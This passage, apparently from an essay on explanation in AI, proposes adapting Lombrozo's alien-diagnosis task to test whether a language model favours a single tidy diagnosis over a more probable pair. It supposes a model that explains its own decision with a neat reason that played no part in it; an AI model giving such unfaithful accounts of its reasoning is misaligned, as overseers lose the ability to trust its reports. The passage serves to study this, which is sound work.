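Lombrozo's alien-diagnosis task would test the charge more directly. Researchers could give a model the alien Treda's symptoms and the base rates of the diseases, then vary the odds between one disease and two. If the model still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable, it would be preferring the lovelier explanation. If it chose the more probable diagnosis but explained one of its own decisions with a neat reason that had played no part in it, the fault would lie in how it explains itself, not in how it weighs hypotheses.
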